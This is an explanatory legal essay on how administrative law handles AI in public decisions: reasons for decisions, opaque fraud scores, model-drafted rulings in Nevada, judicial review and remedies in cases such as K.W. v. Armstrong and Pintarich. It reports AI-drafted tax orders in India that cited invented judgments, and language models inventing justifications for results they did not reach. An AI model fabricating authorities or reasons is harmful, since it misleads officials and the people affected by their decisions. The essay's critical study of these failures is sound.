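> The penalty is 10 per cent of the unpaid tax. You answered "no" when the return asked whether you had let any property, although you had received twelve payments. We conclude that you knew the answer was wrong.
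>
> Software selected your return for checking because the property register lists a second home and you declared no rent. It did not calculate your tax or decide on the penalty. You can object until 30 June.
>
> A. Berger, tax officer

Mrs Lupin can now challenge the third paragraph of the letter if she finds the loan contract, or the fourth if she misread the question on the form. A judge can compare each figure with a document. The letter also gives separate reasons for the penalty, which are needed because unpaid tax does not prove dishonesty. The decision does not depend on the sentence about the software, but that sentence is useful because she may want to ask whether the selection was fair.

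### Honest reasons for following an opaque score

Suppose the officer has no tenancy agreement, only a fraud score of 87 from a model that nobody at the authority can explain. If she writes that she imposed the penalty because of the score, she is honest but gives no valid ground, because the penalty is for undeclared income, not for a high score. If she follows the score and then searches the file for a better-sounding reason, her letter may look adequate but hide why she imposed the penalty.

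A decision-maker can test whether she is relying on an AI score by crossing it out of her reasons. If the remaining reasons still support the decision, she can honestly rely on them and mention that the score prompted the check. Otherwise, she is relying on the score and has to justify doing so.

An officer can sometimes cite a score as a reason, because it may be relevant evidence when a statute requires a prediction, such as whether a business will be able to repay a public loan. She would then have to state what the score predicts, how often it is wrong for similar businesses, and why nothing in the file outweighs it. She needs test results to do this, but she does not need to understand how the model works. Even then, the crossing-out test depends on her own judgment, and like the judge in *Loomis*, she may sincerely believe that she would have decided the same way without the score.

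*Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) examined whether the duty to give reasons can work when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions. It concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and the final text of Article 86 have since narrowed those gaps, but the conclusion still holds for an official who consults a score outside the high-risk list. Leonardo Parona argues in the comparative study that merely deferring to a data-mining algorithm whose grounds are unclear breaches Article 296. It is much less certain how much the official must write about a score that was one of several considerations. *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe* (2026) still describes the protection under the GDPR and the AI Act as fragmented.

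### Humans are black boxes too

Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt think critics ask too much of machines. In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they point out that the law requires officials to give a legal basis that the affected person can challenge. It never requires them to describe how their brains produced the decision or which thoughts weighed most. They would hold software to the same standard, "no more, no less", and leave the authority fully responsible for the result.

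One proposal is an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. A caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. The test is meant for areas with many similar written cases. Its proponents admit that it could entrench the vague explanations that authorities give today.

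Officials do rationalise their decisions, and a readable legal justification is more useful to a claimant than a diagram of a neural network. But courts sometimes care about an official's actual reasons. If she refused a claim out of spite, the refusal is unlawful even if her letter cites the correct rule, and a court can question her about it. A flaw in a model can also affect every case in the country, whereas one official's hidden prejudice affects only her own cases.

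The blind comparison also rewards the more convincing draft, and a language model can write convincingly about a payslip that does not exist. The senior official would therefore have to check both drafts against the file. If a caseworker drafts every decision, the program saves no drafting time, so an office would probably use the method only on a sample.

### The case for interpretable models

Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, prefers models simple enough for people to follow, such as a decision tree in which they can trace each step from an applicant's income and debts to the result. For complex models, analysts use *post-hoc* methods, which estimate afterwards how much each factor contributed. He warns that these estimates may be inaccurate or create misplaced trust, and concludes that a right to an explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable.

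One common post-hoc method uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. Suppose a fraud model starts everyone at 20 points and flags anyone who reaches 60. An income gap alone raises the score to 50, a recent change of address alone raises it to 30, and both together raise it to 90.

- The income gap adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45.
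- The change of address adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25.

The two values add up to the 70 points above the starting level. Without the change of address, the claimant's score would have been 50 and the model would not have flagged her. But if she reads that the change contributed only 25 points, she might not bother to dispute it.

The office could have found this out by running the model again without the change of address. Rerunning it shows exactly what the model does with different data, even when nobody understands its inner workings. Douglas's claim that only interpretable models can support an explanation is therefore too strong, at least since the Court of Justice indicated that such comparisons may be enough.

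His preference is still sound for decisions about benefits and taxes. He accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but an office can measure how much more by testing a simple and a complex model on the same closed files. If the complex model makes 28 errors in 1,000 files and the simple one makes 30, the office loses very little accuracy by choosing the model it can explain.

However, an interpretable model does not guarantee a valid reason. A decision tree may flag a woman for possible fraud because she is under 30 and has moved twice in a year. That rule is easy to understand, but it does not prove that she committed fraud.

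### Drafts from a language model

Language models can now write an entire decision letter. Pesch describes how this might work for a building permit. The applicant submits the documents electronically, and the authority feeds them into the model, which drafts a complete decision with an explanation. An official then checks the draft and issues it, changes it or writes a different decision.

Pesch distinguishes two designs. In one, the language model writes freely and so determines the outcome. In the other, a separate component decides whether to grant the permit, and the language model explains the result. The second design is safer if the component applies fixed rules and passes each step to the language model. But if the component produces only an opaque score, the language model never receives the grounds for the result and has to invent a justification, which the office's automated letter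 then presents as the real reason.

The US state of Nevada has built a system of this kind for unemployment appeals. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the original plan, in which a Google model retrieves state unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions before it writes. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the model receives the transcript of the Zoom hearing and recommends a decision. The referee, a state employee who hears the appeal, then verifies the findings and the law.

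In March 2026, shortly before the planned launch, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency had tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong state law or failed to use all the documents, but its director said the agency had fixed these faults. The contract required nine out of ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wanted a somewhat higher rate. A later opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, stated that the agency had introduced the tool and that claimants could not opt out.

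At 90 per cent accuracy, the referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. The figure measures only decisions, not the reasons for them, so a draft that reaches the right result under the wrong statute might count as a success. The agency should grade decisions and reasons separately.

The tool takes about five minutes to write a ruling, and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore save no time on the simplest appeals but more than two hours on one that would have taken three.

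Pasquale reports a particular danger in Nevada, where a court that reviews a referee's ruling cannot substitute its own judgment for hers and so may be unable to correct a false finding of fact that she overlooked. But the referee has heard the witnesses herself, which puts her in a much better position than an officer who receives only a draft. She could use that advantage by noting whom she believed, and why, before she opens the model's text.

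### Does a fluent text show that anyone reasoned?

The longer letter to Mrs Lupin would once have been fairly good evidence that someone had read her bank statements, because it was hard to write without reading them. A language model can produce the same letter in seconds, including the details about the brother and the loan. Standard paragraphs had already weakened this evidence, but a reader could usually recognise them. Mrs Lupin cannot recognise a model's draft in the same way, because it fits her case.

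Pasquale argues that in many cases the law should require a human to do the reasoning. He draws on the 1995 Australian judgment *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider people's objections to a development but relied on a summary. The court held that the minister had to apply his own mind to the objections, which he could not do from someone else's account of them. By analogy, a referee who reads only the model's summary of a hearing has not considered what the claimant said.

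That argument does not depend on how good the model is, so it is stronger than Pasquale's other claim, that a language model merely predicts words and therefore cannot do a clerk's work. Models now solve hard reasoning problems, whatever one calls the process. The analogy is limited because the Australian statute gave the duty to the minister personally, while ordinary officials may usually rely on assistants for more. Even in a minister's case, Pasquale expects only that the minister consider the core arguments of a 700-page submission, not read every page.

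Proving that an official did not think about a decision is also hard. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but doubted that anyone could reliably define or verify rubber-stamping. An office can at least keep the model's draft with the final text and occasionally ask an official to explain a recent decision without looking at the letter. An official who cannot recall the claimant's main argument an hour after rejecting it probably never considered it.

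### Tax orders with invented judgments

Courts have so far dealt mainly with drafts that contained obvious falsehoods. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) reports an October 2025 ruling by the Bombay High Court. India's tax administration had assessed KMG Wires's income at 279 million rupees, nine times the 31 million the company had declared. To justify part of the calculation, the assessing officer cited court decisions that did not exist. The High Court quashed the assessment and ordered a new hearing. It held that officials must verify AI results before using them, but it based its finding of a breach of natural justice on the officer's failure to consider the company's reply.

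In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court dealt with a similar tax order against the firm Faiz Enterprises. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that a probationary officer admitted drafting the order with AI and citing judgments that were irrelevant or invented. The state offered to reconsider the case, and the court set the order aside. The court also made new instructions for the state's tax officers binding, and officers who disobey them risk being held in contempt of court. Officers must check every authority in an official source. If the AI paraphrases a judgment, they must reproduce the original paragraph. They must also record why a decision that the taxpayer cites does not apply, and the order must show that they applied their own minds to the facts and the law.

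According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the Québec Superior Court annulled a private arbitrator's award because sources that did not exist formed the core of its reasoning, but noted that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part. Although the case concerned arbitration, courts may apply the same distinction to administrative decisions. The highest court of Chubut similarly refused to treat a judge's use of AI as enough to annul the Esquel conviction.

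These courts objected to false authorities and unanswered arguments, which a reader can find by comparing the text with the law reports and the file. A draft with real citations and an answer to every argument would have survived, even if the officer had signed it unread. Gujarat's instruction to find the original paragraph helps with this because the officer has to open the judgment. The same idea would work for facts. A benefits office could require the official to select the decisive passage in the claimant's documents herself, before the model writes anything, and build the letter around it.

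## Challenging a decision before an official or a court

Suppose a benefits office's software stops a woman's housing benefit of €240 a month because it counted a back payment as regular income. The decision letter shows the payslip and the figure, so she can see the mistake. In most countries she would first ask an official with the power to correct it, and go to court only if that fails.

Many people never reach an official or a court. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in regulation leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

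### What the reviewer must reconsider

The GDPR and the UK's Article 22C provide for human intervention in solely automated decisions, but neither specifies what the human must do. In their 2017 guidelines, European regulators said the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. In the woman's case, that might be a letter from her employer about the back payment. If the reviewer only ran the software again on the same payslip, the woman would get the same wrong result. South Africa's grant appeals have this weakness.

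Dutch tax law offers a better model. According to De Bellis, the authority reconsiders the whole decision on the facts at the time of the review, and can repair poor reasoning. Some Dutch scholars value this stage because it can expose automated errors early. Taxpayers in the Netherlands, France and Germany must go through a review before suing. In China they can go straight to court, and in Austria someone in Mrs Lupin's position would have to do so, because the tax authority could not review its own decision.

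A right of appeal may offer little protection, as a case from the US state of Idaho shows. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit that began in 2012, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the software that sets their yearly budgets for care at home. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the appeal process. One of two programme managers first reviewed the file, and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. The department told people they had lost without giving reasons. A hearing officer could then uphold the decision or send it back to the official who had made it, but could not change the budget.

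Idaho had earlier let staff reconsider the software's figures, and 62 per cent of the reconsidered budgets went up. The state then abolished this step. If staff mainly reconsidered budgets that looked too low, 62 per cent overstates the software's error rate. Even so, such a high figure is a reason to examine the software rather than to stop staff from correcting it.

### Whether payments continue during the review

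Neither the GDPR nor Article 22C suspends a decision while someone reviews it, so whether the decision is suspended depends on other law. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an ordinary administrative decision, but not a demand for tax. Under Dutch law, an objection does not suspend the decision by default, and the person has to ask a court for interim protection.

For benefits that people live on, it is usually better to continue payments during a review. Suppose 100 people ask for a review after losing a housing benefit of €240 a month, each review takes two months, and 40 of them turn out to be right. If payments stop during the review, those 40 go without a total of €19,200 that the office owes them. If payments continue, the office pays the other 60 a total of €28,800 that they were not entitled to. The second sum is larger, but the office can try to recover it, whereas a tenant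 who has lost her flat over two months' rent cannot get it back with a late payment.

In *K.W.*, the court ordered Idaho to restore the budgets and barred further cuts until the state sent notices that explained them. The court later extended this protection to everyone in the programme. *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, published by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation that represented the plaintiffs, gives the 16 million dollar figure as the amount the extended order would restore. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the extension.

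Suspending a refusal does not help a new applicant, because she still receives no money. She needs a fast review or an interim payment.

### Can a later review replace approval?

A later review does not satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision. Where the law permits automated decisions, there is a serious argument for relying on review. Approving 10,000 refusals at twelve minutes each takes 2,000 hours. If 500 people ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the office needs only 500 hours, all spent on disputed decisions. The reviewer also hears from the claimant, which an officer checking a draft may not do.

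Suppose 300 of 10,000 refusals are wrong and 60 of the 300 people wrongly refused ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 240 wrong refusals in place. If officers instead had to approve each refusal beforehand and caught only 40 per cent of the errors, 180 would remain, although the officers would also reverse some correct refusals. Prior approval can therefore protect more people than a more accurate review if few people ask for the review.

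In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, because the person may have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the hearing to come after the government stopped disability benefits, which did not depend on financial need. *Mathews* requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard, and the burden on the government.

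These factors look different when people cannot realistically appeal. In Idaho, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not even read the notice. Hearings took two to four hours, after many hours of collecting documents and finding witnesses. When asked how the department made sure that appeals went ahead for people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer, a programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

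The judge required the state to obtain a commitment from someone competent to help the participant before the department reviewed an appeal or confirmed a cut. This is better than a longer appeal deadline, which doesn't help someone who can't read the letter. Finding a helper for each person whose benefit is cut is also expensive, so an office might well decide that it is cheaper to check the cuts first.

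Reviewing a decision after it takes effect seems adequate for small losses that the office can compensate, as long as people can ask for a review. Before an office stops someone's main income, a human should review the case, even if the person affected doesn't object.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

If the woman goes to court, she normally needs a decision to challenge, but software can produce a letter that looks like a decision when no official has made one. The leading case on this problem is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), although the taxpayer there wanted the supposed decision to stand.

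In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer spoke to both men, entered some information into a template for bulk letters, and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. In 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

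Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest and that the tax office could not decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly, and the officer had not reached a conclusion. He wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000, and he had noted a few days earlier that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider" the interest.

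Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the human mental process behind a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an authority could disown its letter by pointing to what an official had privately thought.

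Under the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, a computer-generated letter is generally not a decision if nobody reached a conclusion. A statute can change this by treating a program's output as the agency's decision, as Australian social security law does. The difficulty is greatest where an official is supposed to decide but the software does so in practice. If an officer signs the woman's letter without reading it, she could argue under *Pintarich* that nobody decided to stop her benefit. But the office could use the same reasoning to withdraw a letter that granted the benefit.

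The majority expected such cases to be rare, because an authority would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect any conclusion. Kerr doubted this, and offices have automated far more of their letters since 2018. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that Pintarich could not take the case further, and suggests that the tax office could make the same argument about other automated letters. *Deliberation and automation* calls for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

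Kerr's test seems preferable for people who rely on official letters. Authorities could still undo some mistakes under it, because Australian law sometimes lets them treat a decision with a serious legal flaw as no decision at all. The tax office chose not to make that argument. The test also does not excuse officials who sign letters without reading them, since a court can accept that a letter is a decision and then annul it because the official did not properly consider the case.

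In Conticelli's comparative study, many of the national experts were similarly willing to look at outward effect, and accepted that an on-screen message informing a restaurant owner that she was ineligible could itself be a decision.

### The duty to inquire

English courts can annul a decision if the authority did not find out enough before making it. This rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage a reasonable selection without them. The minister failed Lord Diplock's test, which was whether he had asked himself the right question and taken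 reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

In his December 2026 article, Huq extends this duty of inquiry to the suitability and reliability of AI systems. He argues that how far an official must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. An official who uses a fraud score to decide the order in which she opens files needs to know little about the score. If she stops a benefit because of it, she should know how often it is wrong about people in the claimant's situation. She can't test the model herself, so the authority must test it and give her the results.

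The standard of review makes it hard to challenge a decision for insufficient inquiry. Under *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the AI system's reliability may be so central to a decision that ignoring it is irrational. He also cites *Balajigari* (2019), where the Court of Appeal held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information.

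*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, examines a UK Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. In the pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate, but the Home Office has not published how it measured accuracy. It does not show applicants the summaries and apparently does not tell them that it uses AI. The published evidence on a second tool, which searches information about applicants' home countries, covers users' confidence in its accuracy but not how often it was wrong.

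An official who reads the full interview after the summary probably satisfies the duty under either approach. If she reads only the summary, she may miss the fact on which the claim depends. This would happen in roughly one case in eleven if every inaccuracy mattered. Huq's approach would require an applicant to persuade a court that no reasonable authority would rely on the tool without knowing more about its errors. Craig's would let the court examine for itself whether the tests were good enough for a decision that may send someone back to persecution. Huq's approach has a practical advantage because a judge can adopt it without changing the standard. Craig's seems safer for asylum, though, because judges may otherwise accept weak testing on the ground that some reasonable official might have done so.

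An authority may also never have collected the information. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* applies the *Tameside* cases to systemic data that public bodies could gather but do not. A benefits office could be challenged on this ground if it has never compared its software's error rates for disabled and non-disabled claimants.

### An official who always follows the score

Two older rules apply if an official considers only the score. The rule against delegation does not allow her to hand her power to someone the statute does not authorise. The rule against fettering, which Ponce Solé uses in his argument for human discretion, does not allow her to treat the score as binding.

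In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on certain farmland unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court annulled a refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. By analogy, if a caseworker refuses every hardship payment claim that a supplier's model scores below 50, the supplier is in effect deciding those claims. A minister's civil servants may normally decide in her name, but it is doubtful that this principle extends to a company's software.

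Authorities may still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a firm rule on grants as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials can use a score as a starting point on the same condition. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* warns that algorithms can fetter the discretion the legislature expects officials to exercise, and considers how the arrangements around the algorithm can protect it.

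The claimant has to show that the official would not have listened, and perfect agreement with the score is weak evidence of that if the score is usually right. An instruction not to depart from the score would be much stronger evidence, as would a group of files in which claimants raised different objections and received the same paragraph in reply. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that many government systems are only partly automated and carry a risk of automation bias. An official may therefore fetter her discretion without being instructed to and without noticing.

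The fettering rule protects only discretion. If the law entitles everyone below an income limit to a fixed grant, the official has no discretion to fetter, so a claimant has to show that the calculation is wrong.

### How Idaho's formula came out

To prove that a calculation is wrong, people often need to see how the system works. Idaho at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a "trade secret", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The lawsuit forced the state to reveal it.

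The formula started everyone at a fixed amount, then added or subtracted money for each need an assessor recorded. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing it to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

The formula was based on poor data. The state had begun with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them, about one in five. Many of the others were incomplete or plainly wrong, including one that gave a single person a budget of $24 million. The data also included too few records from one region. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, yet the state had never checked how many people this affected. Nobody could have learned of these problems from an individual budget letter. The judge held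 that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated their constitutional right to due process.

To challenge a budget, people also needed the assessor's scoring booklet. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the questions and answers but not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. Applying the *Mathews* factors, the judge found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest. He suggested disclosing only the relevant pages, under an order preventing wider use.

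The same dispute arose when Idaho considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher did not let benefit recipients see the manual. In 2023 another judge held that keeping the manual from them throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that the state had to disclose the manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another supplier. An authority should settle whether affected people can see a tool's manual before it signs a contract.

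After the plaintiffs won, the parties settled in 2016, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* states that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair replacement system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the work.

### SyRI and the secrecy of fraud detection

Authorities have a better reason for secrecy when they look for fraud, because people who know the warning signs may avoid showing them. The Dutch government made this argument about SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

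On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared the legislation behind SyRI incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The ruling removed the government's legal basis for the system. The court did not order the government to disclose SyRI's risk model, but it held that without this information it could not assess whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified and proportionate.

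*K.W.* gave each participant the material to correct her own budget. The SyRI ruling provided no such material, but it protected everyone the system might have flagged, including people who would never have known about it.

France's exception for software that detects tax fraud rests on a similar concern. In Austria and the Netherlands, an authority would probably have to release statistics, such as the nationalities of the people it had flagged, even if it could keep the model secret. Spain's transparency council ordered access to a program that calculates pensions, but that program had no warning signs for people to evade. The UK benefits department argued that fraudsters could exploit details of its models and rejected a recommendation to publish specific metrics, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Artificial intelligence and automated decision making in public bodies* (2024).

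The argument for secrecy is sound for some information and weak for the rest. If an office reveals that it checks claims with more than three changes of address, a dishonest claimant can avoid a check by keeping to three. But she can't change her age to avoid one, and she gains almost nothing from learning that the model wrongly flags one honest person in ten. An office can therefore publish error rates and results by group, and show each person the data it holds about her. It can keep thresholds and warning signs that people can change from the public, but should let a judge or a court's expert examine them. Once it accuses someone, it also has to disclose the evidence against her, regardless of how it chose her file.

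### Annulment, a fresh decision or the court's own

Suppose the woman proves that €600 of her income was a back payment. What she wins depends on the court's powers.

| Remedy | What happens to her €240 a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | The decision to stop it falls, so payments should resume | The office may stop them again with better reasons |
| Fresh decision by the office | An official reconsiders the claim | She waits, and the office may use the same faulty software |
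| The court's own decision | The court settles the facts and sets the amount | Unsuitable where the law leaves the choice to the office |

If the office refused someone's first claim, annulling the refusal achieves little by itself, because she had no payments to resume. She needs a new decision, preferably with a deadline. De Bellis explains that Dutch courts can set a deadline and give the authority instructions. An English court treats an annulled decision as void from the start and can declare the authority's duties. Some tax courts can instead correct the amount themselves, as in Mrs Lupin's case.

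A court is well placed to decide the case itself when the outcome depends on a formula, because the right answer is then a matter of fact and arithmetic. This works much less well for a discretionary hardship payment, since the judge would be making a choice that the legislature gave to the office. If the court sends such a case back, it should make clear that the official may not rely on the disputed score until someone has tested it.

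Compensation is harder to obtain. Italy's Council of State requires proof of negligence, such as a significant programming error or a serious failure to check that the system was working properly. Regular tests therefore protect the authority as well as claimants. German courts compensate only financial loss from breaches of public law, while people in Italy can also claim for non-financial harm caused by the improper use of their personal data.

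A judgment for one person rarely gets the software fixed for everyone else. In *K.W.*, 16 people represented about 3,600, and the judge ordered the state to draw up a plan for improving and regularly testing the formula. Many legal systems make such group cases difficult. In De Bellis's hypothetical case about a distorted fraud algorithm, an association of unemployed people could probably take part in a lawsuit in Spain, and in Italy or the Netherlands if it met certain conditions, but probably not in Germany, the UK or China. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, acknowledges that judicial review is not the only or even the main way to regulate AI.

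### Proving that the reviewer took part

The office may have to prove that an official really considered the case, and the official's memory will rarely be enough. By the time of the trial in *Pintarich*, the officer could not independently recall his conversation with the taxpayer, and the court relied on the note he had made at the time of the conversation. Uber had no comparable evidence about its reviewers in Kraków and lost on that point.

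| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| The software's output, its version and the data it used | What the reviewer had in front of her |
| The times at which she received, opened and decided the case, and the documents she opened | That she had time and looked beyond the output |
| Her own finding on the disputed fact and her answer to the claimant's objection | That she reached a conclusion and did not fetter her discretion |
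| Her written authority to change the result, and any changes she made | That the power was hers and that she could use it |
| The text she approved and the letter the office sent | That the letter expressed her decision |
| The test results and known faults available to her that day | That the authority made reasonable inquiries about the system |
| Caseloads and overrides for the same period | That careful review was possible in practice |

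Offices are most likely to forget to compare the approved text with the letter. The Australian officer had made a decision about a payment deadline, but the template added a sentence about interest that he did not expect. If the system had shown him the finished letter and required him to approve it, he could have deleted the sentence.

To defend a decision, an authority needs information about the system that dates from when the decision was made. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guide for councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were. A test that the supplier runs after the lawsuit begins may show that the score was reliable, but not that the official had any reason to think so at the time.

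Logs alone do not prove that the reviewing official thought about the case. The best evidence is a note that she wrote herself about the claimant's objection. If a language model drafts the review note as well as the decision, the office will have a note on every case but no evidence that anyone read the file. The software should therefore leave the field for the note blank, and the office should keep the records at least until every appeal deadline has passed.
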